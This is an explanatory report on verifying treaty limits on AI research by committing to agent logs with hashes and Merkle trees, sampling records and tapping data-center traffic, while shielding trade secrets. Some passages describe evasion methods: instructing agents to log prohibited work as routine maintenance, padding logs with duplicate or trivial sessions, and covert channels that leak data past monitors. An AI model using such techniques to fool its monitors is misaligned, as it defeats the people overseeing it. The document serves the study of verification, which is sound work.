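# Protecting trade secrets and military information in logs shared with treaty verifiers

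## What the logs contain and who must not see it

An AI agent is a program, built around a large language model, that works through a task in many steps. It reads files, writes and runs code, looks at the output and decides what to try next. AI companies now give agents a growing share of their own research, and some researchers want states to agree on limits to that work. Each party to such an agreement would need evidence that the others were keeping it. The most detailed evidence is the agent log, which records the request an agent received and everything it reasoned, wrote, ran and obtained. The log can also hold a company's unpublished ideas, its customers' files and the work of its country's armed forces, so no state will simply hand it to a rival. Proposals for checking logs without exposing them include digital fingerprints, random samples and sealed computers that return only a yes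 or no.

No agreement of this kind exists yet. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. A month later the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, examined their case and found good evidence that automation is advancing but much thinner evidence about the risks. It recommended spending on verification technology now, and wrote that, by an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side of verification. By the American account, the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to open a channel for reporting incidents. According to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), neither comes with any means of verification or enforcement.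 The two presidents later agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions, but according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

### Why counting chips is not enough

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, is the fullest treatment of the problem so far. It starts from a draft agreement that Scher and three colleagues published in 2025. The agreement limits chips, and it limits research because better algorithms would otherwise keep raising the capability of the remaining chips. Some research would be prohibited, and other research would be controlled, meaning allowed under monitoring. Scher leaves open where to draw the line between the two, which is itself a hard dispute.

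Inspectors can count chips and measure the electricity they draw, but they can't determine from either what the chips are for. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) points out that training a model meant to benefit society takes the same hardware as training one meant for crime, and that the two differ at most in code and data. Research is even harder to identify, because an experiment can use so few chips that it goes unnoticed in a building that holds thousands. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two large language models, took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a standard Nvidia data-center chip.

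The verifier therefore has to learn something about content. Scher's catalog of 28 mechanisms includes classifiers that scan the prompts, tool use and outputs of AI models, automated review of code and experiment logs, and a duty to keep records and hand over selected ones on request. Automation makes such records far more informative, because an agent does much of its thinking in text that software can save in full, while a human scientist writes down only a fraction of hers. Scher adds that intensively monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than intensively monitoring people.

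*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two jobs: checking that declared uses of computing power follow the rules, and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Agent logs help with the first. They help with the second only inside known data centers, by accounting for what the machines there did, and cannot reveal a data center that nobody has declared. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest challenge and thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are the most likely way to find them.

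### Host, verifier and neutral party

The host is the state or developer whose logs are shared, and the verifier is the treaty body or rival state that checks whether the host complied. Many papers call the host the "prover". In a reciprocal agreement, each state is both host and verifier.

Shavit describes the host as a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography for a party that may gain by breaking the rules but will break them only if it can still appear compliant. This assumption is useful because it means a fair chance of getting caught is enough to deter the host. It is prudent to assume that the verifier follows the agreed procedure but remembers everything it learns. Both parties should be assumed to be very capable. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask readers to imagine the United States and China checking each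 other, with well-resourced state agencies trying to defeat the checks.

The host usually includes several groups with different interests. A developer worries about competitors, while its government worries about foreign armed forces, and each may want to hide things from the other. The logs also contain secrets of the developer's customers, who did not sign the treaty. Host and verifier sometimes use a neutral intermediary, such as a third state that holds the records or a site that both have inspected. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a data center that both sides have inspected, which would run computations on sensitive material without exposing it to either one.

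### One million sessions, 200 of them prohibited

In a hypothetical example for comparing the methods, a host runs a data center where agents complete 1,000,000 sessions in a quarter. A session is one agent's work on one task. Two hundred of the sessions belong to a prohibited project. The other 999,800 are lawful and include customer service, software maintenance, controlled research, and perhaps some work for the defense ministry.

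Only 200 of the million sessions, or one in 5,000, are prohibited. If a human inspector took ten minutes over each record, reading them all would take more than 80 working years, so human review would be impractical even if the host were willing to show everything. The verifier also does not know how many sessions are prohibited. From outside, an honest host with a million sessions and no prohibited project looks identical to this one, so a good method has to catch the violator while placing little burden on the honest host.

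### A session record, field by field

One of the lawful sessions comes from a host that sells access to an existing model. An engineer there wants to run the model on fewer chips. Her team tried discarding a third of the model's working memory of the text it has read, but its answers about long documents got worse. She asks an agent to find out why.

| Field | What this record holds | Secrets the field can carry |
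|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The engineer's request, including what her team tried | The research idea in one sentence; in other sessions, a customer's name or the aim of a military project |
| Reasoning | Five possible causes, and why the agent rejects four of them | Ideas, and the dead ends that a rival could then avoid |
| Code | Changes to the software that runs the model | The algorithm in working form; vulnerabilities in the software |
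| Tool calls | Commands, files opened, systems contacted | The layout of the internal network, the location of the weights, a password typed into a command |
| Data | Several hundred customer documents, for testing | Customers' information, training data, classified material |
| Results | Quality scores before and after the repair | Proof that the idea works; the strength of unreleased models |
| Time | Start, end and length of each step | Surges of work before a product launch or a military operation |
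| Compute used | Type of chip, number of chips, chip-hours | Total capacity, once someone adds up the sessions |

A verifier would learn the most about a session's purpose from the prompt and the reasoning, but those fields also reveal the most secrets. In the example, removing the sentence about the model's memory would protect the idea but also remove the evidence that the session was ordinary engineering on an existing product.

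Time and compute are harmless to disclose for a single session but sensitive when added up across many. If the host disclosed only the compute field for all 1,000,000 sessions, the verifier could work out how much computing power the data center delivers and how the host divides it between products and research. Yet Scher and Thiergart's "compute accounting" requires those totals. The host keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier checks it, and together they establish that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

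Tool calls pose a more immediate danger. When an agent repairs software, the log shows which flaw it found and where, and anyone who reads the log before the host installs the repair can use the flaw to break in. This could happen even if the verifier is not malicious, because its computers may be easier to break into than the host's, and a store of a rival's logs would attract other intelligence services.

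Military work makes logs more sensitive even when it accounts for few of the records. Harack and colleagues assume, as one of their deliberately pessimistic premises, that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive purposes and that future treaties may have to cover even those uses. The secrets may be simple facts. Harack and colleagues point out that armed forces that regard their chips as a source of power will not want an adversary to know where all of them are. They add that a state may be bluffing about its strength, and an accurate log would expose the bluff.

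### Why ideas are harder to protect than weights

Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are what most people imagine a spy would steal. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and as of December 2025 nobody had publicly confirmed a case of weight theft. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, a security researcher at the American research organization RAND, explained that weights attract thieves because they are the combined result of the computing power, training data and algorithmic improvements used to make them.

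Weights are also large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If a guard allowed one megabyte a day out of the building, copying out the whole model would take about 5,500 years. Agent logs pose little risk to the weights, because when an agent loads a model, the log normally contains the file's name and not the numbers inside.

The engineer's idea, by contrast, fits in the prompt. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report co-authored by Nevo, describes such insights as compact, widely applicable and easy to transfer. They are scattered through code, documents, messages and people's memories, and can leak through a conversation or a glance at a screen. Limits on the volume of data leaving a site work well for weights but do almost nothing to protect insights, because any limit that lets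 a useful report out also lets out a 200-character sentence describing the idea. The host also cannot take an idea back from an inspector who has understood it.

The value of such ideas is easier to estimate in bulk than one at a time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, algorithmic improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. A rival that obtained a year's worth of improvements it didn't already have would benefit about as much as if it had tripled its chips. Most leaks would be worth far less, since companies often discover the same things independently, but the host cannot know in advance which leaks would matter.

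Existing defenses are not strong. Barnett and Scher, in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), judged that protection of algorithmic secrets is probably more neglected than protection of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly propose compartmentalization, splitting knowledge up so that few people hold all of it. A verifier with the right to read any log in a data center would undo this, because it could see across compartments that the host's own researchers cannot cross, and it would be acting for the party the host most wants to keep out.

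### Showing too much, or letting a false claim pass

A method for checking logs can fail by leakage, where the verifier learns more than whether the host complied, or by letting a false claim of compliance pass. Shavit required any monitoring system to have a low risk of leaking the developer's proprietary information and to be robust to cheating, even by government hacking groups. He called robustness the more important requirement. A host with valuable secrets would probably put secrecy first, as would its government.

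Fear of leakage has damaged arms control before. Harack and colleagues recall that Saddam Hussein kept obstructing United Nations weapons inspectors in part because he feared that what they learned about his security apparatus would help foreign powers attack his regime. They also cite trade secrets as one of the main reasons the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, since effective checks would have required collecting information about civilian biotechnology companies. Another reason was that the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them, but few people would say the same about advanced AI. The severity of the conflict between verification and secrecy depends on the method, and Harack and colleagues note that a mechanism that demonstrated compliance and revealed nothing else might avoid it entirely.

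The host in the example could pass off a false claim by leaving the 200 sessions out of the log, rewriting them afterwards, or telling its agents from the start to describe the project as routine maintenance. Scher warns of the last method and compares it to the tricks people use to get past the safety filters of today's chatbots. The host has to show that something did not happen, which Harack and colleagues observe takes far more evidence than showing that something did. The limited supply of chips helps, because a hidden project cannot have used any chip-hour that the host can account for, but it helps less with small projects. If the 200 sessions used an average amount of computing power, an inspector would need measurements accurate to two parts in ten thousand to notice them missing.

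Either failure is easy to avoid if the other is ignored. A host that handed over all 1,000,000 records in full would give the verifier the best chance of finding the project, but would also reveal everything in the table above. Scher lists a scheme in which five or more employees from different divisions sign a statement that no prohibited research is under way. This leaks nothing and costs almost nothing, but he thinks it would not work against a highly competent adversary. An innocent host that is wrongly suspected also usually has to reveal more to clear itself.

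### Hashes, signatures, enclaves and attestation

A hash is a short fixed-length fingerprint of data. Changing one character of a record changes its hash, and nobody can run the calculation backwards to recover the record. A digital signature is a value that the signer computes from a message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the message and whether it has changed since. Neither proves that a record is true, because a host can hash and sign a false log as easily as an accurate one.

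An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated part of a computer that keeps its contents hidden even from the machine's operator. Scher and Thiergart suggest that enclaves could help with verification by running only code that both sides had approved, without giving either side access to the sensitive data, but they doubt that existing AI chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which program it is running. The signature relies on a secret key stored inside the chip, and an attacker who extracts that key can sign statements about programs that never ran.

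## Committing to logs by hash and opening them on challenge

A host can commit to a log record without revealing it by publishing a hash of the record. The verifier can later issue a challenge, which is a demand to see a particular record, and the host opens that record by handing over a copy that matches the hash. The verifier sees everything in the record it asked for, but the other records stay closed, and the host cannot rewrite a record after learning which one the verifier wants. Most other methods of checking logs also start with a commitment, because a redacted record or an enclave's answer proves little if the host can swap the log beforehand.

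### From a record to a root and back

Suppose the host in the example commits to its 1,000,000 sessions. The protocol has eight steps.

1. The host saves the record of session i as an exact string of bytes, rᵢ.
2. It draws a salt, sᵢ, which is a secret random number of 256 bits. Every record gets a fresh one.
3. It computes the salted hash cᵢ = H(i ‖ sᵢ ‖ rᵢ). H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ means writing one string after another. The result takes up 32 bytes however long the record is.
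4. It lines up the salted hashes and combines them in pairs, so that parent = H(left ‖ right). It then pairs the parents in the same way and continues until one hash remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root.
5. It signs the root and publishes it. Those 32 bytes commit it to every record.
6. The verifier picks a session number and sends it as a challenge.
7. The host hands over the record, its salt and its inclusion path, which consists of the neighboring hash at each level of the tree.
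8. The verifier recomputes the salted hash, combines it with the first neighbor, combines the result with the next one, and so on upwards. It accepts the record if it arrives at the published root.

With only four records, the host would open record 4 by also sending the hash of record 3 and the hash that covers records 1 and 2. Each extra level doubles the tree's capacity, so 20 levels hold 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 records, and the host fills the 48,576 spare places with commitments to empty records. An inclusion path for any of the million sessions is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A laptop can build the tree in seconds, with about two million hash computations. For larger logs, *Right to History* (2026), a proposal for Merkle logs of AI agents' actions, cites an earlier result that a log of 80 million events needs only 3 KB of proof.

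The host cannot answer a challenge by substituting a more innocent record for the one requested, because the tree ties each hash to its position. Cryptographers call this positional binding, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses Merkle trees for the same reason. The order of the steps also matters, because a host that knew in advance which records would be checked would only have to keep those clean. In *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking AI training, the auditors select what to check only after the provider has posted its commitments.

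The host could still try to replace a whole root or give different roots to different verifiers. Publishing every root in one public place prevents the host from giving out different ones. To guard against replacement, each new signature can also cover the previous signed root, so that changing an old root breaks every later link. *Mandato* (2026), a logging system for AI agents, chains its records this way and has an outside service timestamp the root of each batch.

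### Binding and hiding

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines the two properties a commitment needs. Binding, which protects the verifier, means that nobody can feasibly open the same commitment to two different messages. Hiding, which protects the host, means that the commitment leaks nothing about the message.

To break the commitment, a host would have to find two records with the same hash. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, estimate that this would take about 2¹²⁸ computations for a 256-bit hash. A million specialized chips, each trying 200 trillion hashes a second, would need about 54 billion years.

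But hash functions can become less secure with age. Researchers produced two documents with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function, a result experts had expected for years. Rival states may also distrust each other's standards, so Philippe and colleagues suggest that each side propose a function it trusts and that the parties combine the two. Publishing both hashes side by side would be enough for binding, since a forger would have to break both at once, but a weakness in either could expose the record. Philippe and colleagues therefore point to special combinations that preserve both binding and hiding.

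The salt keeps the verifier from working out hashed information by guessing. If the host hashed each session's project name without a salt, a verifier with a list of 1,000 projects that the developer might be running could hash all 1,000 names and look for a match. This would take a laptop about a thousandth of a second and wouldn't require reversing any hash. With a secret 256-bit salt, the verifier would have to guess the name and the salt together, which is not feasible.

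The host also needs a different salt for each record. If it reused one salt, the first opening would reveal that salt, and the verifier could then test guesses against all the other hashes.

The host may want to commit to the fields of a session record separately, so that it can open the compute used without opening the prompt. *Mandato* does something similar with the tool calls of AI agents, replacing sensitive values, such as personal data, with hash commitments that the operator can open later. A full session record is long and hard to guess, but many of its fields are short, so each field committed separately needs its own salt.

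### What the commitments themselves reveal

Even if the host never opens a record, the verifier can learn something from how the host publishes its commitments.

- If the host publishes a list of salted hashes, the verifier can count the sessions. If it publishes only the root, the length of the first inclusion path still gives the number to within a factor of two. A path of 20 hashes means between 524,289 and 1,048,576 places in use, unless the host padded the tree.
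- If the host publishes a commitment whenever a session ends, the verifier can see surges of work.
- If the host cuts long records into blocks and hashes each block, the number of blocks gives away the size of the record.

Batching and padding hide most of this. The host in the example runs about 11,000 sessions a day. It could publish one root at the same hour every day, from a tree that always has 32,768 places. Dummies would fill the unused places. The verifier would receive 32 bytes a day whether the data center was busy or idle, and an inclusion path would shrink to 15 hashes, or 480 bytes. The host can hide the exact record sizes by padding each record to one of a few standard lengths.

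Padding protects less once the challenges begin. If a third of the places hold real sessions, about a third of random challenges will land on one, and after 1,000 challenges the verifier could estimate the total number of real sessions to within about 10 percent. Batching gives the host time to rewrite logs before it commits them, up to a day with a daily root and up to three months with a quarterly one.

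### What a matching hash cannot prove

A matching hash shows only that the file is unchanged since the host committed to it, and the log could have been false from the start (*A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, 2026). The commitment still makes lying harder, because the host must write any false records before it knows which ones the verifier will open, and it cannot change them later to fit a power reading or a whistleblower's account.

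Even by challenging every record in the tree, the verifier would not find the 200 prohibited sessions if the host had never entered them.

A root also doesn't show that the host still has the records, because it remains valid after the host deletes them. *OVIG* assumes that the provider keeps its evidence available. A treaty would need a rule for records that the host claims to have lost, or a guilty host could claim to have lost the incriminating ones. Lack of storage would be a poor excuse, since the whole quarter's records would fit on one large hard drive if they averaged 10 megabytes each. Accidental loss is more plausible, because the host has to keep the exact bytes. Saving a log in a new format, or dropping one random number from a header, would make the hash impossible to reproduce.

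### North Korea's sites on a hidden map

In *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, Glaser and Philippe (2017) proposed that states make commitments of this kind to their warhead inventories long before they agree to show them. A later treaty could then draw on records made at the time. The same would work for agent logs, and a company could start committing to its logs today at almost no cost.

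Philippe and colleagues applied the idea to North Korea. Under earlier American plans, the country would have been asked to declare at the outset where all its nuclear weapons, materials and production sites were. If the talks collapsed, the declaration would serve as a target list. The authors call their solution an escrow, although no third party holds anything.

The design places a grid over the map of the country, with points one minute of latitude and longitude apart, or roughly a mile. Each of the 151,200 points has its own leaf, or end node, in a Merkle tree. The point's coordinates, written as an 18-digit binary number, give the route from the root to the leaf, with each digit meaning left or right at one level. A leaf contains a commitment either to a site or to the fact that there is none. With only 100 to 200 sites expected, nearly all the leaves would be empty. The empty leaves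 let North Korea prove that it declared nothing at a given point without revealing anything about the points around it. North Korea's diplomats could bring the root to the first meeting on a piece of paper.

The host can also reveal its declaration for each site in stages. The outer message contains a random number from the host, another from the inspectors, the type of facility, its coordinates and status, and the hash of an inner message. The inner message gives the numbers of warheads and missiles and the amounts of uranium and plutonium. North Korea could open the outer message months before the inner one. The inner message needs its own salt, since an inspector could otherwise guess the warhead count and check the guess against the hash. Because the outer message includes the inspectors' random number, the host must have made the commitment after receiving that number, so it can't present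 an old declaration as current.

A challenge begins when the United States suspects an undeclared site and names its coordinates. North Korea then opens the leaf for that location. If the site is in the declaration, both sides plan an inspection for later. If it is not, North Korea has to accept a special inspection to show that nothing prohibited is happening there. The paper argues that this risk would give North Korea a reason to declare everything from the start. It favors letting inspectors pick declared sites at random, but accepts that North Korea may insist on choosing the order and begin with sites that others already know about.

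The map could help catch missing sessions. A host could give each chip one leaf per hour and commit in that leaf either to the sessions that ran or to the claim that the chip was idle. For 10,000 chips over a quarter, that makes about 22 million leaves, each with a path of 25 hashes, or 800 bytes. If a power meter showed that a chip was busy during an hour the host had declared idle, the verifier would know which leaf to challenge.

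The comparison no longer holds at the inspection. Inspectors can visit a missile base and count what is there because the base stays in place. Once a session has finished, the verifier can only judge it from the record or by running the logged work again.

### Three hundred silos, two hundred of them empty

*Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025), a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes a scheme that uses no inspectors. A state promises, without any treaty, to keep no more than 100 missiles in its 300 silos. It publishes a list of all 300 silos. It also draws up a secret list of 200 empty silos, adds a random number to each line, hashes each line and publishes the hashes.

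Every six months a public random number picks two lines. The state reveals both, anyone can check them against the published hashes, and the same random number decides which of the two silos the state must show to be empty. The state could leave the lid open for commercial satellites to see, since no state would leave a missile and its warheads exposed to the weather. Or it could livestream the opening and leave a painted pattern beside the silo for satellites to find later. The random number comes from a neutral source that neither the state nor its critics can steer, such as a University of Chile service that uses earthquake signals and Santiago public transport data.

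The draw takes place about a day before the demonstration, to leave the state too little time to empty a loaded silo. But according to the paper, removing the warheads takes at least several hours and removing the missile several more, which could add up to less than a day. The scheme would then depend on satellites detecting the work.

A state can also cheat by listing the same silo on two of the published lines. Suppose it has 150 missiles deployed and only 150 empty silos to fill 200 lines. If it lists 50 loaded silos as empty, each demonstration has a one in four chance of landing on one. If it instead lists 50 of the empty silos twice, every silo it has to show will be empty. Revealing two lines at a time is meant to expose duplicates, but the chance that both lines are for the same silo is only about 1 in 400, or about 5 percent over ten years of demonstrations. A host could do the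 same with agent logs by entering lawful sessions twice to account for the chip-hours of a prohibited project. A tree with one fixed place for each chip and hour would make this much harder.

The scheme also hides slightly less than Patton and Podvig suggest. They calculate that it would disclose only 20 empty silos in a decade, but each draw reveals two lines, so the number could reach 40.

Their worked example uses ten-digit salts and shows only the first eight characters of each hash. A real version would need both to be longer. Eight characters allow about 4.3 billion values, fewer than the ten billion possible salts, so for about nine silos in ten, a state could find a salt that makes a published shortened hash match a different silo. Publishing the full hashes would prevent this but expose the list, because 300 silos and ten billion salts make only three trillion combinations, which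 a good graphics card could try in minutes. Full hashes with 256-bit salts solve both problems with negligible overhead.

UNIDIR's scheme remains a plan. Its report outlines a field experiment, ideally at one of the 50 empty American missile silos, but gives no results.

### Hashing everything that enters or leaves a data center

In both arms control designs, the host makes its own commitments, and inspectors or satellites catch the false ones. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" that would sit on every cable between a data center and the outside world, hash all the traffic and send the hashes to the verifier. The host would store the traffic and have to produce it on challenge.

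In the first of two stages, the device cleans each packet of data. A host could hide messages in header fields that the sender can fill freely, or in the exact timing of the packets, so the device overwrites those fields with random numbers and releases the packets on a fixed schedule. To produce random numbers that neither side can steer, the host's equipment and the verifier's each commit to a number, then both reveal theirs, and the device combines the two.

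The device then hashes the contents of the packets in groups. Only the hashes go to the verifier, through an optical fiber with a splitter that sends a copy of the light to the host. The host can check that nothing else is leaving and recompute the hashes from its own data, but it cannot interfere. The verifier watches the host's equipment with splitters of its own. This avoids the need for a chip that both sides trust, because the authors consider such trust very hard to establish between rivals.

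When the verifier challenges a hash, the host looks up which prompts and answers it covers. If each hash covers a group of 150 packets, and two prompts produced 120 and 70 packets, the first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 packets of the second. The host sends both prompts and answers to a guarded facility, which rebuilds the packets and compares their hash with the challenged one. The verifier never reads the prompts or answers. Smaller groups mean storing more hashes, but checking a single hash for a whole month would mean rerunning a month of work.

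One estimate is for 100,000 Nvidia chips of the H100 generation, working at full speed and sending every token (a word or part of a word) in a separate packet. In a year the verifier would have to store up to 200 petabytes of hashes and the host 1,260 petabytes of traffic. The host's hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center. Larger groups and simple compression would reduce the storage by several orders of magnitude. The traffic would be about 320 gigabits per second, and a reprogrammable chip costing around $4,000 could hash more than that with 13 percent of its circuits.

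These hashes have no salt, so the traffic has to be hard to guess. If each hash covered one token from a vocabulary of 200,000, the verifier could hash every possible packet and find the matches. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialized chip could recover plausible sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet or hashing 100 packets together.

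The verifier also learns how busy the data center is from second to second, because the hashes arrive as the traffic flows and each covers a fixed number of packets. A companion note, Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026), describes a version in which the verifier also receives packet headers and timestamps, which would reveal more.

So far the design exists only as a software simulation, which ran at about 39 megabits per second, some 8,000 times slower than its worst case requires. The paper argues that others have already built each component at full speed, and it calls for a hardware prototype and for specialists to attack it. The design also assumes that data can leave the building only through the cables, so someone has to watch for hidden radio transmitters and signals sent through the power lines.

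Even then, some hidden messages would get through. AI models do not always give exactly the same answer twice, so a check has to tolerate small differences, and a host could use them to encode information. The paper estimates this channel at up to 40 megabits per second for 200,000 chips, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that makes the answers exactly repeatable could close most of it. The host could also fake hardware failures and encode information in when an answer breaks off. That would yield only about a kilobit a day, too little to steal a model but enough to send a 200-character research idea in less than two days.

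This matters more for research than for other prohibited work. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining danger is a secret computation inside the building that needs to send out only a tiny result. Many experiments fit that description, since a single bit is enough to report whether a new method worked.

Most of what an agent does between receiving an engineer's request and sending its final report stays inside the data center, where taps at the boundary would miss it. Cankaya estimates that boundary taps would cost less than 0.01 percent of the price of a data center, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 percent for taps on the network that connects the chips to storage and 0.2 to 1.5 percent for taps between the chips. Taps on the storage network could show which models and data sets an agent loaded. The traffic between chips is too large to store in full, so the verifier would have to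 rely on samples.

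## Choosing which records to open

Once the host has committed to its logs, the verifier chooses which records to challenge. It can challenge a random subset (sampled disclosure) or the sessions it considers most suspicious. Random sampling lets both sides calculate in advance how likely a violation is to be found and how many lawful records the host will have to show.

### The chance of drawing a prohibited session

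Let N be the number of sessions, K the number of prohibited ones and n the number the verifier opens. In the example, N is 1,000,000 and K is 200. Suppose that the verifier draws session numbers one at a time and the same number can come up twice. Each draw misses the prohibited project with probability 1 − K/N, or 0.9998. The chance P of drawing at least one prohibited session is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − K/N)ⁿ

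For a 95 percent chance, n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9998, which comes to 14,978 draws.

Opening the same record twice is a waste, so in practice the verifier would skip repeats. Each lawful session it draws then leaves fewer lawful ones behind, and the next draw is slightly more likely to hit:

P = 1 − (N−K)/N × (N−K−1)/(N−1) × … × (N−K−n+1)/(N−n+1)

This lowers the required sample to 14,866. The saving of 112 is about the number of repeats to expect in 14,978 draws.

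A simpler formula approximates the sample size. Each prohibited session is left out of the sample with probability 1 − n/N, so all K are left out with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^K. Setting this to 0.05 gives n ≈ N × (1 − 0.05^(1/K)). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, plans its inspections with a similar approximation. According to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the exact sample size is at most three items smaller in every case that matters for those inspections. In the example, the approximation gives 14,868, two more than necessary.

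| Prohibited sessions among 1,000,000 | Sample for a 95% chance, repeats allowed | Sample for a 95% chance, no repeats | Share of all records | Reading time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,497 | 1,496 | 0.15% | 249 hours |
| 200 | 14,978 | 14,866 | 1.5% | 2,478 hours |
| 10 | 299,572 | 258,865 | 26% | 43,144 hours |

The verifier doesn't know K, so it has to choose the smallest project worth catching. Nuclear inspectors face the same choice. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes how the IAEA's advisers defined the goal of inspections with four numbers: the quantity of material that matters, the time allowed for detecting its loss, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. They proposed values in 1977 and called them provisional.

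If all 14,866 opened sessions are lawful, the verifier can say that it had at least a 95 percent chance of detecting a prohibited project of 200 or more sessions, but it can't rule out that one existed. Plant inspectors work under the same limit. According to the North American Plant Protection Organization, sampling can show with a known confidence that infestation is below some level, but can never prove that a pest is absent. Inspectors commonly use 99 percent confidence for plants meant for planting and 80 to 95 percent for fruit, vegetables and cut flowers. For the verifier, a 99 percent chance of detecting a 200-session project would require opening about 22,800 records.

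The number of records the verifier must open depends on the share that are prohibited. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random challenges would have a 96 percent chance of exposing a host that misreports 0.1 percent of its records, however much traffic the data center handles. But the host could exploit this by having its agents run trivial extra sessions. Nine million of them would cut the share of the 200 prohibited sessions to a tenth of what it was, and the verifier would have to open about 149,000 records.

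### Five thousand lawful sessions for every prohibited one

Five inspectors could read 14,866 sessions in a quarter, so labor is no longer an obstacle. Shavit reached a similar conclusion about inspecting chips. He estimated that 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021, could examine enough chips worldwide to have a 90 percent chance of catching any very large training run within a month of its end.

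Secrecy remains a serious problem. On average, only three of the 14,866 sessions would belong to the prohibited project, but the inspectors would read all of them in full, including the prompts, reasoning and code. An honest host would also have to open 14,866 sessions.

Opening 1.5 percent of sessions can also expose much more than 1.5 percent of the host's projects. A sample with a 95 percent chance of including a session from a prohibited project of 200 sessions has the same chance of including one from any lawful project of that size. If the developer had 500 secret research projects of that size, the inspectors would read at least one session from about 475 of them. One session may be enough to reveal an idea that fits in a single prompt. As long as people read the records, uniform random sampling can't reliably find prohibited projects of a given size without also exposing nearly every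 lawful project that is as large or larger.

The verifier could accept a lower chance of detection. According to Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a host that wants to stay hidden is deterred when the probability of detection times the penalty for getting caught exceeds the expected gain. If the penalty were four times the gain, a chance slightly above 25 percent would be enough. Reaching that level takes about 1,440 sessions, and reaching 50 percent takes 3,460. But rival states may be unable to impose such a penalty, and a government that expected a decisive lead from the project might accept a much higher chance of getting caught.

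Cankaya wants to eliminate manual inspection of records where possible, for both confidentiality and scale. In his design, the sampled records go into a sealed environment inside the host's facility, where software checks them and releases only a result in an agreed format.

### Drawing numbers that neither side can steer

A host that picked the sample would avoid the prohibited sessions, while a verifier that picked it could target the sessions most likely to contain valuable research and claim the choice was random. The sample also has to be drawn after the host has published its commitments.

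The two sides can draw the sample with the same joint random numbers that the network gateway uses, where each side commits to a number before either reveals one. They combine their numbers digit by digit in binary, writing 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they match. The result is random if at least one side picked its number at random. Both sides then hash the result with 1, then with 2, and so on, and turn each hash into a session number until they have the whole sample.

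The weak point is that the party revealing second learns the result before the other does. A guilty host could work out which sessions the draw would open and, if they would expose it, claim that its machine had failed and ask for a new draw. If the sample had a 95 percent chance of catching the host, one free rerun would raise its chance of escaping from 5 percent to 9.75 percent, and ten reruns would raise it to 43 percent. The agreement would therefore have to treat a failure to reveal like a refused challenge.

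Public sources of randomness remove that excuse, because neither side can withhold the number. Besides the Chilean service, Patton and Podvig list similar beacons in the United States and Brazil, which publish a new 512-bit number every 30 or 60 seconds. A service called drand is run by a community of operators, so no single one controls it. Even the EuroMillions lottery would work, since it broadcasts its draws twice a week and several countries keep the results. If the agreement names the minute of the draw in advance, anyone can repeat the calculation that turns the published number into a sample. However, both sides have to trust the operator, and China would probably not accept an American beacon.

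### Weighting by compute, project or agent

In a uniform sample, a two-minute customer query is as likely to come up as a week-long experiment. The verifier could instead weight the draw by computing power, making each session's chance of selection proportional to the chip-hours it used. If the 200 prohibited sessions used 1 percent of the data center's chip-hours, 299 draws would give a 95 percent chance of hitting one. If each used only a tenth of the chip-hours of an average session, the same chance would take about 150,000 draws. Compute weighting therefore works well for finding large experiments but poorly for the small ones behind many algorithmic ideas.

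It also closes two loopholes. Trivial extra sessions no longer dilute the sample much, because they use little computing power. The host also no longer gains by packing its 200 sessions into ten very long ones, which under uniform sampling would force the verifier to open 259,000 records. Similarly, Shavit found that training a model on fewer chips for up to 100 times as long would lower a host's chance of getting caught by less than 5 percent, and that using more chips for less time would raise it.

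But the weights must be accurate, or the host could claim that its prohibited sessions used almost no chip time. The tree with one place for each chip and hour would help, because drawing a place at random automatically weights the sample by chip-hours. The opened records would then come disproportionately from the developer's biggest experiments, which may be the ones it most wants to protect.

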